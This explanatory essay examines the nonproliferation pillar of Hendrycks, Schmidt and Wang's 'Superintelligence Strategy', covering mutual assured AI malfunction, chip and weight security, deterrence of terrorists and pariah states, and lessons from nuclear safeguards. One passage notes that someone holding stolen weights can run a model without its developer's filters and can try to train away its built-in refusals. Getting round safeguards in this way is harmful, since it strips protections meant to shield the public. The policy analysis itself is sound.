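# Keeping Advanced AI from Terrorists and Rogue States: The Nonproliferation Pillar of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

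## Background: deterrence by sabotage, AI chips and model weights

*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, is a policy paper on artificial intelligence and national security. It was released in March 2025 in two versions, a general one and a fuller one for specialists. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang then ran Scale AI, a company that prepares data for AI developers. The paper is about superintelligence, which they define as AI that surpasses people in nearly every domain. Nobody had built such a system when they wrote, and much of the paper concerns what governments are likely to do before someone does.

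The strategy has three parts. Under deterrence, great powers refrain from seeking AI dominance because their rivals threaten to sabotage any attempt. Under nonproliferation, the same powers keep dangerous AI capabilities, and the chips behind them, away from "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states. Under competitiveness, a country uses AI to strengthen its economy and armed forces, and makes advanced chips at home so that a crisis over Taiwan cannot cut off the supply. The strategy includes nonproliferation as well as deterrence because the threats that restrain a superpower would probably not restrain a terrorist.

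### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) is a form of deterrence based on what a state has to fear when a rival comes close to superintelligence. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* describes two cases. If the rival keeps control of the system, it may gain the power to dominate everyone else. If it loses control, the system may endanger every state, including the rival's own allies. Both cases are bad for the other state, so it has a reason to stop the project without first working out which one it faces.

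Six months later, Hendrycks and his colleague Adam Khoja described the first case in more detail in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025). They argue that a state with sole access to superhuman AI scientists could develop missile defences, drones and cyberweapons good enough to undermine nuclear deterrence, and could keep producing new weapons faster than anyone could counter them. The route they consider most likely is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without human involvement, rather than merely assisting human researchers, and each generation designs the next. A lead of a few months could then grow too large for any rival to close. They therefore treat the start of a recursion as a red line that would justify sabotage.

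A state that wants to sabotage a rival's AI project starts with espionage, because it has to know how far the rival has got before it can sensibly interfere. It can then escalate to covert operations that degrade a training run (the long computation that produces a model), cyberattacks on the data centres, and finally physical strikes on the buildings. Hendrycks and Khoja think that frontier AI projects are easy targets because the hardware costs billions of dollars, the buildings that house it are too large and hot to put underground easily, and most laboratories guard their secrets poorly. To keep sabotage from turning into a wider war, the 2025 paper recommends that states tell each other in advance which acts would bring which response, place data centres far from cities, and let rivals see some of what goes on inside them.

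The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side strikes first because the other would strike back. The parallel is loose, and Hendrycks and Khoja call it "pedagogical". Nuclear deterrence relies on retaliation after an attack, whereas MAIM relies on pre-emption, with rivals disabling an AI project before it succeeds. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore argue that MAIM does not share two familiar requirements of nuclear strategy. A state does not need an arsenal that can survive a first strike, and it does not need to be identifiable as the saboteur, because the risk of losing a project is a deterrent regardless of who would sabotage it. They also require less of MAIM than of nuclear deterrence, since it has to hold only for some years, until states can move to an arrangement they can verify.

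### How a model comes to exist

Both sabotage and nonproliferation depend on some physical facts about AI models. The models at issue are neural networks, which consist of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. The numbers that record these strengths are the model's weights. Software sets the weights during training. It feeds the network enormous amounts of text or other data, typically has it predict what comes next, and adjusts the weights after each error to make the next prediction slightly better. All of the trained model's abilities, from translating Portuguese to finding a flaw in a program, are stored in its weights.

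The nudging takes a vast amount of arithmetic. Both the arithmetic and the hardware that performs it are usually called compute. Ordinary processors are too slow, so developers use AI chips, chiefly graphics processing units (GPUs) such as Nvidia's, which do many calculations at once. The first stage, pre-training, uses the most compute. It occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of these chips for weeks or months, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than a hundred experts. A second stage, post-training, refines the result with selected examples and rewards for good answers, and needs much more human labour. Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

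Training an AI model produces a file of numbers called weights. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives the sizes of two models whose weights the company has published. The larger has 116.8 billion weights, most of them stored in just over four bits each, and its file takes up 60.8 gibibytes. That fits on a cheap memory stick or in the memory of a single 80-gigabyte GPU. The smaller model is a fifth of the size and runs on a machine with 16 gigabytes of memory, which many laptops have. Copying such a file costs almost nothing and leaves the original intact, and the copy works as well as the original wherever there are chips to run it.

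### Why running a model takes so much less than training it

Unlike training, running a finished model (engineers call this inference) does not change its weights. The chips take in a request, pass it through the network and produce an answer.

The Chinese company DeepSeek describes two models in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) and has put the weights of both online. The smaller, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, has 284 billion weights, of which about 13 billion are used at each step. DeepSeek trained it on 32 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AMD gfx90a* (2026) describes running the model on one server with four AMD accelerators. The server produced about 89 tokens of output a second for a single user, far faster than anyone can read, and about 1,300 a second in total when handling 64 requests at once. It processed long inputs at roughly 10,000 tokens a second.

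Training the model on the same server would take about three centuries. At 10,000 tokens a second, passing 32 trillion tokens through the network once would take about a century. Training also has to work backwards through the network after each prediction to find out how every weight should change, and by the usual rule of thumb this takes twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass. To finish in two months, the trainer would need about 1,800 such servers, or about 7,000 accelerators. That is an underestimate, because it ignores the extra memory that training requires, the time lost when machines wait for one another, and the failed experiments that come before a successful run.

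The gap is narrower for larger models and heavier use. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the larger of the two, has 1.6 trillion weights. Even at half a byte each, they take up about 800 gigabytes, more than the accelerators in that server can hold, so running the model would take perhaps two such servers. A company with millions of customers has to run a great many copies at once, which takes data centres full of chips. Recent models also tend to do better when they can work through a problem at length before answering, which uses more compute. The number of chips someone needs therefore depends on the purpose. A terrorist cell with questions about a pathogen could manage with one server, if it had the weights of a model able to answer them, but a pariah state would need more than one to run thousands of AI agents probing foreign networks day and night.

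### Two ways to reach users, and three places to intervene

A developer can release a model in closed or open-weight form. A closed model stays on computers the developer controls, and customers use it through a website or an interface that lets their own software send it requests. All requests and answers pass through the developer's system, which can include filters that block harmful material. The developer can also study how people use the model, change it or withdraw it. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the weights and anyone may download them. Users then run the model on their own chips, where the developer cannot monitor them. They can also train it further on data they choose, at a small fraction of the original cost, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

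The 2025 paper proposes three kinds of nonproliferation measures, each applied at a different point on the path from chip to user.

Under compute security, governments would track where high-end AI chips are, monitor shipments and inventories, and stop smugglers from diverting chips. Features built into the chips, such as location reporting, could help. Hendrycks and colleagues model these measures on controls on uranium and plutonium. In the post that announced the paper, *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, Hendrycks says the aim is to keep rogue states and non-state actors from acquiring large amounts of compute, and that denying chips to powerful states is a separate question and not the paper's focus. The amount matters because a control that reliably catches a shipment of 7,000 accelerators would put the training run in the example out of reach, but a buyer who already has the weights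 may need only four.

Information security protects a model's weights once training produces them, along with the research ideas that would help others train their own. A thief who copies the weights gets the result of training without needing the cluster, the data or the months of work. In the same post, Hendrycks asks developers to prioritize protection against terrorists and disloyal employees over protection against superpowers, which he considers far harder and arguably much less crucial. Information security cannot protect weights that a developer chooses to publish.

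AI security applies at the last stage, when people use the model. Superintelligence Strategy compares it to the way firms that make DNA to order screen requests and refuse to supply the sequences of known pathogens. An AI company would likewise detect and block attempts at misuse. The paper also uses the term to cover keeping AI systems under human control, which is a separate subject. Screening works best while users can reach the model only through its developer. Someone who has stolen or downloaded the weights can run the model without the developer's filters, and can try to use further training to remove the refusals built into the model itself.

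Outsiders can also copy some of a closed model's abilities by using it. In distillation, a developer trains a smaller "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher". This cannot advance the frontier, since it requires a stronger model to learn from, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists distillation among the ways advanced capabilities spread, even from closed models. Some researchers have fine-tuned a highly capable model with as few as a thousand examples from a leading one. Distillation does not require the teacher's weights, and the person collecting the examples may look like any other customer to the company that runs the teacher.

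## Why the 2025 proposal adds denial to deterrence

A threat works only on someone who believes it and fears the result. Hendrycks and colleagues think that great powers fit this description and terrorists do not, so they add nonproliferation to MAIM. Their argument rests on six premises:

1. The threat of sabotage restrains a rival only if the rival behaves predictably and has something to lose.
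2. Terrorists meet neither condition.
3. AI could give terrorists the means to harm very large numbers of people.
4. In biology and in the hacking of infrastructure, attackers have the advantage, so giving everyone the same AI would not cancel out the danger.
5. Governments and companies can withhold what a terrorist would need, chiefly chips and model weights.
6. The great powers all have an interest in withholding these things, even while they compete with one another.

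The paper also claims that MAIM weakens if rogue regimes acquire large stocks of AI chips. MAIM relies on a few governments watching one another's data centres and taking one another's warnings seriously. A rogue regime with a large cluster would give them one more project to watch, and its leaders might ignore their warnings. On this view, chip controls help keep the peace between the great powers, apart from any effect on terrorism.

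### Threats and denial

Political scientists distinguish two kinds of deterrence. In deterrence by punishment, a state threatens to harm something its adversary values. In deterrence by denial, it makes an attack so difficult that the adversary no longer expects to succeed, for example by reinforcing cockpit doors. *Deterring Terrorism* (Trager and Zagorcheva 2005) applies both kinds to terrorist groups and sets out what each requires. Both require the adversary to understand the threat and, at least to some degree, weigh the drawbacks of attacking against the benefits. For punishment, the state must also be able to reach something the adversary values more than the attack. The adversary must believe it will be spared if it doesn't attack, because a group that expects punishment whatever it does has no reason to refrain.

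Nonproliferation is a more direct form of denial. A group that cannot obtain a model able to design a pathogen cannot use that model, whatever the group believes or wants. The policy is therefore useful against adversaries whose motives a government does not understand.

MAIM does not fit neatly into either category. Sabotage is a kind of punishment, but it mainly takes away the project, and Hendrycks and Khoja compare it to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. Sabotage also needs a conspicuous target, such as a frontier data centre, which a terrorist group running a stolen model on one server does not have. Even a terrorist as prudent as any government would have little to fear from a saboteur who could not find the server, so the contrast between great powers and terrorists is partly about hardware.

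### Which terrorists a threat can reach

The 2002 US National Security Strategy said that traditional deterrence would not work against terrorists. People who take this view usually argue that terrorists are irrational, willing to die, or too hard to find for a state to retaliate. Trager and Zagorcheva dispute all three arguments. Terrorist groups generally rank their goals and choose the means that serve them best, and deterrence requires much less than perfect rationality. A large attack also requires financiers, suppliers and recruiters, many of whom don't want to lose their money or freedom. And a state that cannot find every member of a group can still set back the group's cause, for instance by giving military aid to the government the group is fighting.

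Most groups have a local cause that a powerful state could damage in this way. In an article published in the winter of 2005–06, Trager and Zagorcheva count 42 foreign groups on the State Department's terrorism list and judge that the vast majority cared more about a local agenda than about attacking the United States. One of their examples is the Lebanese movement Hezbollah. In 1996 Israel bombarded southern Lebanon and 400,000 people fled north, but hundreds of rockets still fell on northern Israel. The United States then brokered an agreement that curbed the attacks. Hezbollah promised not to attack targets inside Israel, and Israel promised not to attack Lebanese civilians. The article describes the agreement as generally successful. War broke out in the summer of 2006, so the restraint lasted about ten years.

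The premise that terrorists cannot be deterred is therefore too broad. But Trager and Zagorcheva make an exception for highly motivated groups whose aims are the exact opposite of the state's. No threat outweighs such a group's goals, and the state has no bargain to offer it. For the United States, they put only parts of the al-Qaida network in this class. They also warn that such a group may go quiet while it prepares a larger attack, and that a government could mistake the quiet for success. These few groups are presumably the ones most interested in a weapon that kills indiscriminately, so the premise still holds in a narrower form. Trager and Zagorcheva think that denial, unlike punishment, could work against every kind of group.

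AI could also weaken threats of punishment that work today. In the 2025 proposal's account, a would-be attacker gives up when the risk of detection and punishment outweighs the benefit of a successful attack multiplied by its chance of success. Suppose a cell values success at 100 units and the expected harm to itself from detection and punishment at 10. With a 5 per cent chance of success, the expected benefit is only 5, so the cell does not attack. If an AI model raises the chance to 20 per cent, the expected benefit rises to 20 and the cell goes ahead, although its motives and the policing are unchanged. Denying it the model would keep the threat of punishment effective. A capable model might also replace some of the specialists a plot now needs, who are often the people a government can most easily deter. Both effects depend on how much the model helps.

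This kind of forecast calls for caution. Trager and Zagorcheva quote the political scientist Graham Allison, who wrote in 2004 that a nuclear terrorist attack on America in the following decade was more likely than not, but none occurred. The Cato Institute's *Nuclear Alarmism* describes a habit of moving the same fear from large countries to small ones and then to tiny groups of terrorists. However, Allison's failed prediction does not settle the matter. Terrorists may have had little interest in nuclear weapons, or denial may have kept them from getting the material.

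### Governments that might arm terrorists

A terrorist group could also get its weapons from a government, which does have something to lose. In *The Sham of All Fears*, Lieber and Press (2013) examine whether a state might secretly give terrorists a nuclear bomb. They reason that a leader with no fear of retaliation would use the bomb himself, so giving it to terrorists makes sense only for a leader who expects to remain anonymous. To test that expectation, they looked at how often investigators identify the perpetrators of conventional terrorist attacks. Investigators did so in 36 of the 37 attacks that killed at least ten people in the United States or a major ally. *States Will Not Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists*, a Belfer Center policy brief by Lieber and Press, puts the rate for high-casualty attacks in general at 73 per cent. They argue that it would then be easy to trace the group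 to its sponsor, because most groups have only one or two sponsors and Pakistan was the only sponsor of terrorism with nuclear weapons or enough material to make one.

This is only partly reassuring about AI. Lieber and Press mostly credit intercepted calls, informants and tips from allies, which would help trace an attack with any weapon. But the list of suspects may not be short for an attack that used AI, because copies of a model's weights are identical, several governments and companies might hold them, and anyone can download an open-weight model. Unlike a bombing, an outbreak of disease might also look natural at first.

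Their argument also covers only weapons that a state gives away deliberately. When a reader asked about security services that act on their own, Press replied that a bomb might reach a rogue commander if a regime collapsed, but that this was a different danger from the one they had assessed. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New Study Downplays Threat of "Nuclear Handoff," But Nuclear Terrorism Threat Remains* (2013) makes the same reservation in its title. Levi considers both routes in *Deterring State Sponsorship of Nuclear Terrorism*, asking how to discourage governments from giving weapons away and how to encourage them to improve their security. With AI, theft is probably the more worrying route, because a thief can copy a model without removing anything the owner would miss. Threats may persuade a government to guard its models better, but stopping a thief still depends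 on that security.

### North Korea is a different problem

Hendrycks and colleagues put small pariah states in the same category as terrorists. North Korea is the hardest case for that grouping because it has a capital, an army and a ruling family that an enemy could destroy. It first tested a nuclear weapon in 2006 and has never used one in war. When Trager and Zagorcheva wrote, North Korea was on the American list of state sponsors of terrorism. They expected that powerful states could deter such governments from supporting large attacks, though perhaps not small ones. As an example of states responding to threats, Hendrycks and Khoja point out that American generals have indicated they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on infrastructure with nuclear force, and that no rival has brought down the American power grid.

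So North Korea seems deterrable, at least where the stakes are highest. But its nuclear weapons also deter other countries, and a government that wanted to sabotage a North Korean data centre would have to consider how North Korea might respond. Threats of massive retaliation are also useless against smaller offences, such as the cryptocurrency thefts North Korean hackers have carried out for years, because nobody believes them. Denial is attractive because it avoids a dangerous confrontation with North Korea, which is a different reason from the one that applies to the most committed terrorists, against whom confrontation does not work.

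Hendrycks has not consistently defined who counts as a rogue actor. In the podcast interview *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (2025), by Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, he uses "rogue actors" to mean terrorists and others who are imprudent or have no instinct for self-preservation. That description fits North Korea's Kim family poorly, since it has held power since the 1940s. In the Daily Caller News Foundation's *Defense, Tech Leaders Warn AI Could Unleash A New Cold War*, the targets are terrorists, criminal networks and "random states".

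Pariah states and terrorists call for different controls. Tracking large shipments of chips could hold back a pariah state but does little against a terrorist cell that needs only one server, so stopping terrorists depends mostly on the people who guard the weights and screen requests. Companies will find a pariah state much harder to keep out than a terrorist cell because it employs professional hackers.

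### Why the attacker's advantage matters

"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that some fields favour the attacker. In the interview with Frazier and colleagues, Hendrycks names advanced virology and attacks on critical infrastructure. If AI helped defenders as much as attackers, there would be a good case for letting everyone have it, because withholding it would also deprive the people who repair weaknesses.

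Pathogens and attacks on infrastructure may be special cases because defending against them is slow. A pathogen spreads by itself, while people have to design, test, manufacture and distribute a vaccine. Infrastructure software is also slow to fix. A phone company can send a fix to millions of phones overnight, but the software that controls a power station may be decades old, and the operator may have to shut down the plant to replace it. If an AI system finds a flaw in that software, an attacker can use it the same day, while the operator may have to wait months for a chance to fix it.

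Defence can still beat attack in some areas. In ordinary software, a developer who gets a powerful model early can find and repair flaws before anyone else looks for them. Lawder reported for Reuters in May 2026 that Mythos, a model from the AI company Anthropic, had exposed major security vulnerabilities. A list of vulnerabilities is as useful for fixing them as for exploiting them, so the outcome depends on who has it first and how fast they act.

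Nonproliferation can affect that order. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that it is temporary and say it gains time. A two-year delay would help a lot if utilities replaced their old control software and governments prepared to make vaccines faster, but very little if they did not. Advocates of resilience would put more effort into those defences from the start.

### Whether the great powers want the same thing

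Hendrycks argues that countries can cooperate even while threatening to sabotage each other, and his clearest example is biology. A superpower has little use for biological weapons because it already has nuclear ones, but a small group could use them to threaten a superpower. In the interview with Frazier and colleagues, he calls biological and chemical weapons "poor man's atom bombs" and sees the same reasoning behind the ban in the Biological Weapons Convention. He has made a similar argument about chips. Just as the United States benefits when Russia keeps track of its fissile material, great powers should want one another to keep track of their own AI chips.

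Because the proposal does not aim to deny chips to powerful states, China could cooperate without accepting limits on its own AI. Hendrycks told the Daily Caller News Foundation that cutting China off from chips might eventually encourage it to invade Taiwan, so that the United States would lose its advantage too.

Kevin Frazier, the interviewer, raised the possibility that China might let armed groups in the Middle East have advanced AI in order to draw the United States into a war there. Hendrycks thought this would be imprudent because many advanced capabilities would be difficult to pass on without others, though he did not claim to have settled the question. His argument is reasonable for a general-purpose model but weaker for a narrow tool, such as drone-guidance software, which a government could give to a proxy without also providing knowledge of virology.

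Diplomacy in 2026 gives the premise some support. After President Trump met President Xi in Beijing in May, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices "to make sure nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models". Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026) quotes the remark, which describes an aim close to that of the 2025 paper. China's foreign ministry confirmed an "intergovernmental dialogue" on AI a few days later. Semafor found that some people in Washington saw value in a channel, though they were wary of trusting China, while others expected it to backfire.

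Less has followed than the May announcement suggested. The leaders' September summit in Washington ended without a formal AI agreement. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) note in *Before the first AI crisis* that American officials had, however, announced plans for a line to report AI incidents. In November, The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) described a dialogue in which the two sides would share testing methods and alert each other to serious incidents. These measures would be useful, but they would not keep chips or models away from terrorists.

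China's interest in exporting AI conflicts with this shared interest in nonproliferation. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reported that Beijing was courting the rest of the world with open-source AI at the time of the September talks. DeepSeek and other Chinese companies publish their models' weights, so anyone can download them, including terrorists. This can continue as long as Beijing cares more about foreign users and influence than about the harm the models could do at their current level. The shared interest will probably grow as models become more dangerous, but by then some of the dangerous ones may already be public.

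### Terrorist-proof or superpower-proof

An AI company has to decide whom it is guarding its model weights against. Hendrycks prefers to stop terrorists and disloyal employees first, which would put the company at SL3 or SL4 on the security scale published by the research organization RAND, below SL5, the highest level.

Hendrycks's reasoning rests partly on how much AI companies would lose by fully securing themselves against Chinese spying. In the interview with Frazier and colleagues, he describes American AI development as basically an "open book" to China. A previously unknown flaw in Slack, the messaging service, could let spies read the internal discussions of several leading companies, and flaws in iPhones could expose individual executives. He estimates that at least a tenth of the top researchers at these companies are Chinese nationals. He does not accuse them of spying, but thinks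 the Chinese government could put pressure on them through their families. To close all these gaps, a company would have to dismiss many of its researchers, obtain security clearances for the others and move them into secure facilities. He expects that this would take years, drive away much of the workforce and make the company less competitive.

Hendrycks also thinks that successfully hiding an AI project's progress would be dangerous, because a government that can't see how far its rival has got may assume the worst instead of waiting. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that rivals could view some ways of hardening AI projects against sabotage as a drastic escalation. They add that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting the leading projects or stealing their best models. Hendrycks's precedent for openness is the Open Skies Treaty,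 which allowed its members to fly over and photograph one another's territory.

The proposal therefore tolerates a good deal of espionage between great powers, but would require the companies being spied on to keep their model weights from everyone else. These aims are compatible in principle. A rival can use messages, satellite images or inspections to learn how far a project has progressed without taking the model, and a company can guard its weights more closely than its conversations. The remark about Russia is harder to reconcile with securing the weights, because it implies that a rival is kept from going to war partly by the hope of stealing models, as well as watching them.

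Once a foreign intelligence service has stolen a model, the original developer can protect only one of the two copies. Terrorists can then try to hack the intelligence service's network or bribe its staff to get the other. The United States would have an interest in how well China guarded weights stolen from an American company, but it seems very unlikely that either government would raise the subject at a summit.

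A company also cannot leave a security gap open to only one intruder. If Chinese intelligence can exploit a flaw in Slack, so can anyone else who discovers or buys it. Hendrycks told the Daily Caller News Foundation that rogue groups, which may now have a handful of competent hackers, could one day run 100,000 hacking AIs at once. Defences that can stop a terrorist group today may not be enough then. North Korea's hackers already work for a state, and the paper's definition of rogue actors includes small pariah states. A company that applied this definition would have to keep out at least one government's intelligence service, and would bear some of the costs that Hendrycks hoped to spare it.

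## Fissile-material controls as the model for AI chips

The 2025 paper models its chip controls on the system governments built to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues want countries to treat advanced AI chips "like we treat enriched uranium". For uranium, that means a treaty in which most countries give up nuclear weapons, inspectors who check where the material goes, and an understanding among exporters about what they will sell.

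The system works because nobody can make a nuclear weapon without fissile material, which is either highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction. An enrichment plant raises the share to a few per cent for power stations, and uranium counts as highly enriched at 20 per cent or more. Plutonium forms inside reactor fuel, and a reprocessing plant extracts it from the spent fuel. Both kinds of plant are large and difficult to build. No terrorist group has built one, so a group that wants a bomb has to steal or buy the material.

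### The bargain of 1968

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) divides countries into two classes. *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, from the United Nations' disarmament office (UNODA), defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that made and exploded a nuclear device before 1967. That covers the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. These five promise not to give nuclear weapons to anyone and not to help other countries make them. All other members promise not to make or acquire them, and to accept inspections of all their nuclear material in peaceful use. In return, every member keeps the right to nuclear energy and can expect help with it, and the nuclear powers promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. A member can leave on three months' notice.

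The treaty was weak at first. Carl Robichaud, who works on nuclear risk at the grant-maker Longview Philanthropy, compares it in Asterisk to a white picket fence. France and China stayed out for years, as did several countries with active weapons programmes. Yet nine states have nuclear weapons today, fewer than the 15 to 25 that President Kennedy warned in 1963 might have them by the 1970s. Robichaud's main explanation is that most governments able to build a bomb weighed the benefits and drawbacks and decided against it. Alliances, sanctions and a growing norm against nuclear weapons all pushed them towards that decision.

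In the 2025 paper, MAIM would make the great powers vulnerable to one another before they agreed on joint controls, and nuclear history gives this order some support. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear era. One of them, by Boudreaux and colleagues, argues that the NPT became possible only after the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and saw a common interest in stopping further spread. An earlier American plan for international control had failed because the Soviet Union saw it as an attempt to lock in American dominance. Boudreaux and colleagues think a similar agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers share an idea of what stability would look like.

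### The treaty and terrorists

According to Hendrycks and colleagues, the NPT "united powers to keep fissile material out of terrorists' hands". That is a poor description of the treaty, which does not mention terrorists, theft or guarding material. The promise not to transfer weapons "to any recipient whatsoever" covers terrorist groups, but it concerns finished explosive devices. The clause on fissile material requires exporters to insist on inspections when they supply a country without nuclear weapons. The inspections are meant to catch a government that diverts its own material into a bomb programme.

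The treaty also requires the least of the countries with the most weapons material. The treaty's five nuclear powers accept inspections voluntarily, and only at selected facilities, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined, accept inspections only for specified items. A chip treaty modeled on this one would exempt the United States and China, which have most of the world's AI chips.

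The NPT has probably still made nuclear terrorism harder. When fewer countries hold weapons material, there are fewer places to steal it from, and a plant that keeps careful accounts for inspectors is more likely to notice a theft. But these are side effects, and governments dealt with terrorists directly in later measures, such as the Security Council's Resolution 1540 of 2004. Robichaud explains the small number of nuclear states by arguing that the treaty worked largely because governments chose restraint. That explanation does not apply to terrorists, because the case for denial in the 2025 paper assumes that they will not restrain themselves.

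### How inspectors account for material

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, carries out the inspections as part of a system it calls "safeguards". The system's basic unit is the "significant quantity", which the IAEA's safeguards glossary defines as roughly the amount of nuclear material from which someone might be able to make a nuclear explosive. That amount is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or enough highly enriched uranium to contain 25 kilograms of uranium-235. Both figures allow for losses during manufacture.

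The operator of a plant keeps accounts, and inspectors check them by weighing containers, taking samples and measuring radiation. At the end of each period they apply an equation:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − removals − closing stock

A large reprocessing plant might start the year with 300 kilograms of plutonium, receive 5,000 kilograms in spent fuel and ship out 4,900, leaving 400 kilograms according to its records. If the operator measures the stock and finds only 360, then 40 kilograms are unaccounted for, enough for five bombs.

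A gap in a plant's plutonium accounts does not necessarily mean that any was stolen, because some plutonium sticks to pipes and every measurement is slightly wrong. The glossary gives 1 per cent as the normal error in a reprocessing plant's plutonium accounts. On 5,000 kilograms, that is 50 kilograms, or six bombs' worth, so a gap of 40 kilograms is unremarkable. Suppose that inspectors set the alarm threshold so that an honest plant would exceed it one year in twenty. If the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 50 kilograms, the threshold is about 82 kilograms. Stealing 8 kilograms would then raise the chance of an alarm from 5 per cent to only about 7. A thief would have to take about 165 kilograms, enough for 20 bombs, to face a 95 per cent chance of an alarm.

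Balancing the accounts monthly would help, because the same 1 per cent of a twelfth of the plutonium is about 4 kilograms. But the plant would have to stop and measure its stock far more often, and a patient thief could still take less than a kilogram a month unnoticed.

The IAEA also monitors nuclear material between measurements. Inspectors seal containers so that they can tell whether anyone has opened them. Some seals are wire loops with unique markings, while others send a signal through a fibre-optic cable and log every opening. Cameras record when no inspector is present, and radiation detectors at doorways register material leaving. Inspectors also wipe surfaces with cotton cloth, because tiny traces can reveal past work with uranium or plutonium. If a seal is broken, inspectors know to measure the contents again, since a broken seal alone does not prove theft.

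IAEA safeguards take a lot of work. In 2024 the agency carried out more than 3,000 field checks at over 1,300 facilities and other locations. The IAEA (2025) counted 191 states with safeguards agreements in force in mid-2025.

Accounts of declared material also do not rule out a secret stock. Under a basic agreement, inspectors mostly see what the government declares. Iraq ran a covert weapons programme that was discovered only after the 1991 Gulf War. The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and wider access and which about 140 states have accepted. Even with those powers, it takes years to establish that a country is hiding nothing. According to a 2026 EU statement to the IAEA's board, the agency has reached that conclusion for 75 states and is still evaluating 63 others. A register of AI chips would have the same weakness, since it would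 cover only registered chips.

### What happens when inspectors lose access

Iran shows how quickly the accounts can become useless. The IAEA aims to detect the diversion of one significant quantity of highly enriched uranium within a month, as it reminded Iran in July 2025 (IAEA, 2025). Israel and the United States had bombed Iran's nuclear sites a few weeks earlier, and Iran has not let inspectors back into them. In November 2026, the Associated Press reported that the agency had been unable to verify Iran's stock of near-weapons-grade uranium since the bombing, about 17 months earlier (*Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed while it is under threat*, 2026). An IAEA report (2026) describes a letter warning Iran that, without declarations and access, the agency could not conclude that no material had been diverted.

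According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the agency still does not know exactly where a new Iranian enrichment plant is or whether it contains nuclear material. Iran declared the plant, at Isfahan, on 12 June 2025. Inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, but the bombing began that day.

This complicates a strategy that combines sabotage with chip tracking. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to give states leverage to demand inspections. Iran was still admitting inspectors when an attack was only a threat, which fits their view. Since the attack, however, Iran has refused to discuss monitoring while America threatens more attacks. A government whose data centres had just been bombed would have a similar reason to keep the location of its remaining chips secret.

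### Rules for exporters

In 1974 India exploded what it described as a peaceful nuclear device. The main nuclear exporters began meeting in London soon afterwards and became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Its members agree on guidelines and apply them through their own laws, without a treaty.

The IAEA's glossary describes two sets of export guidelines. The first covers nuclear material and goods made specially for nuclear use, such as reactors and reprocessing plants. These items are on a "trigger list", so called because exporting one triggers a demand for safeguards. The buyer must also physically protect the material and accept limits on transferring it to others. The second covers dual-use goods, which have ordinary industrial uses but could contribute significantly to a bomb. Buyers have evaded both, most famously through the network of the Pakistani engineer A.Q. Khan.

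AI chips resemble the dual-use goods more than they resemble uranium, because nearly every buyer has a legitimate purpose. The 2025 paper proposes similar rules for chips. A seller would apply for a licence that names the chips, the recipient and any planned transfers, and buyers with a good record could skip the licence if they reported every resale or move. Officers would visit data centres to check that the chips were still there, possibly aided by tamper-evident cameras like those in nuclear plants.

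### Chips and weights compared with uranium

The nuclear comparison works much better for chips than for model weights.

| | Fissile material | AI chips | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Producers | Countries with enrichment or reprocessing plants | A handful of companies | Any developer with enough chips, data and skill |
| Counting | Weighing and sampling, with errors | Exact, by serial number | Impossible once copies circulate |
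| Civilian uses | Few for weapons-grade material | Very many | Very many |
| Ageing | Lasts for decades or longer | Newer chips overtake it within years | Newer models overtake it, but it never wears out |
| Copying | Impossible | Requires an advanced chip factory | Almost free |
| Smallest dangerous amount | Several kilograms | Thousands to train a large model, a few to run one | One copy |

Chips are easier to account for than bulk plutonium because inspectors can count them instead of measuring them. For separate items, such as sealed fuel assemblies, the IAEA expects the material unaccounted for to be exactly zero, and it investigates any other result. If a data centre has 100,000 chips on its register and an inspector finds 99,990, ten are missing, and measurement error can't explain the difference. Inspectors would still have to watch for methods of concealment that the IAEA's safeguards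 glossary describes for nuclear plants, such as replacing missing items with dummies or borrowing items from another site during an inspection.

A missing chip is harder to find than missing plutonium, though, because it is not radioactive. Hatz notes that Sastry and colleagues, who made the case in 2024 for governing compute, acknowledge this limit. Satellites will not spot one server in an office, but a large cluster is easier to detect because of its size and electricity demand. According to the 2025 paper, satellites should easily spot undeclared data centres.

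Sastry and colleagues also point out that the release of a model's weights has no direct nuclear parallel. When a thief copies a file, the owner's stock does not change, so the material unaccounted for in the accounting equation is zero.

Civilian use is another weak point in the comparison. Iran's power reactor at Bushehr runs on uranium enriched to 4.5 per cent, which nobody can turn into a bomb without enriching it much further. Governments can therefore restrict the dangerous grades without disrupting the electricity supply. AI chips can't be separated into safe and dangerous grades in this way, because a hospital and a hacking group can use the same type of chip and even the same AI model.

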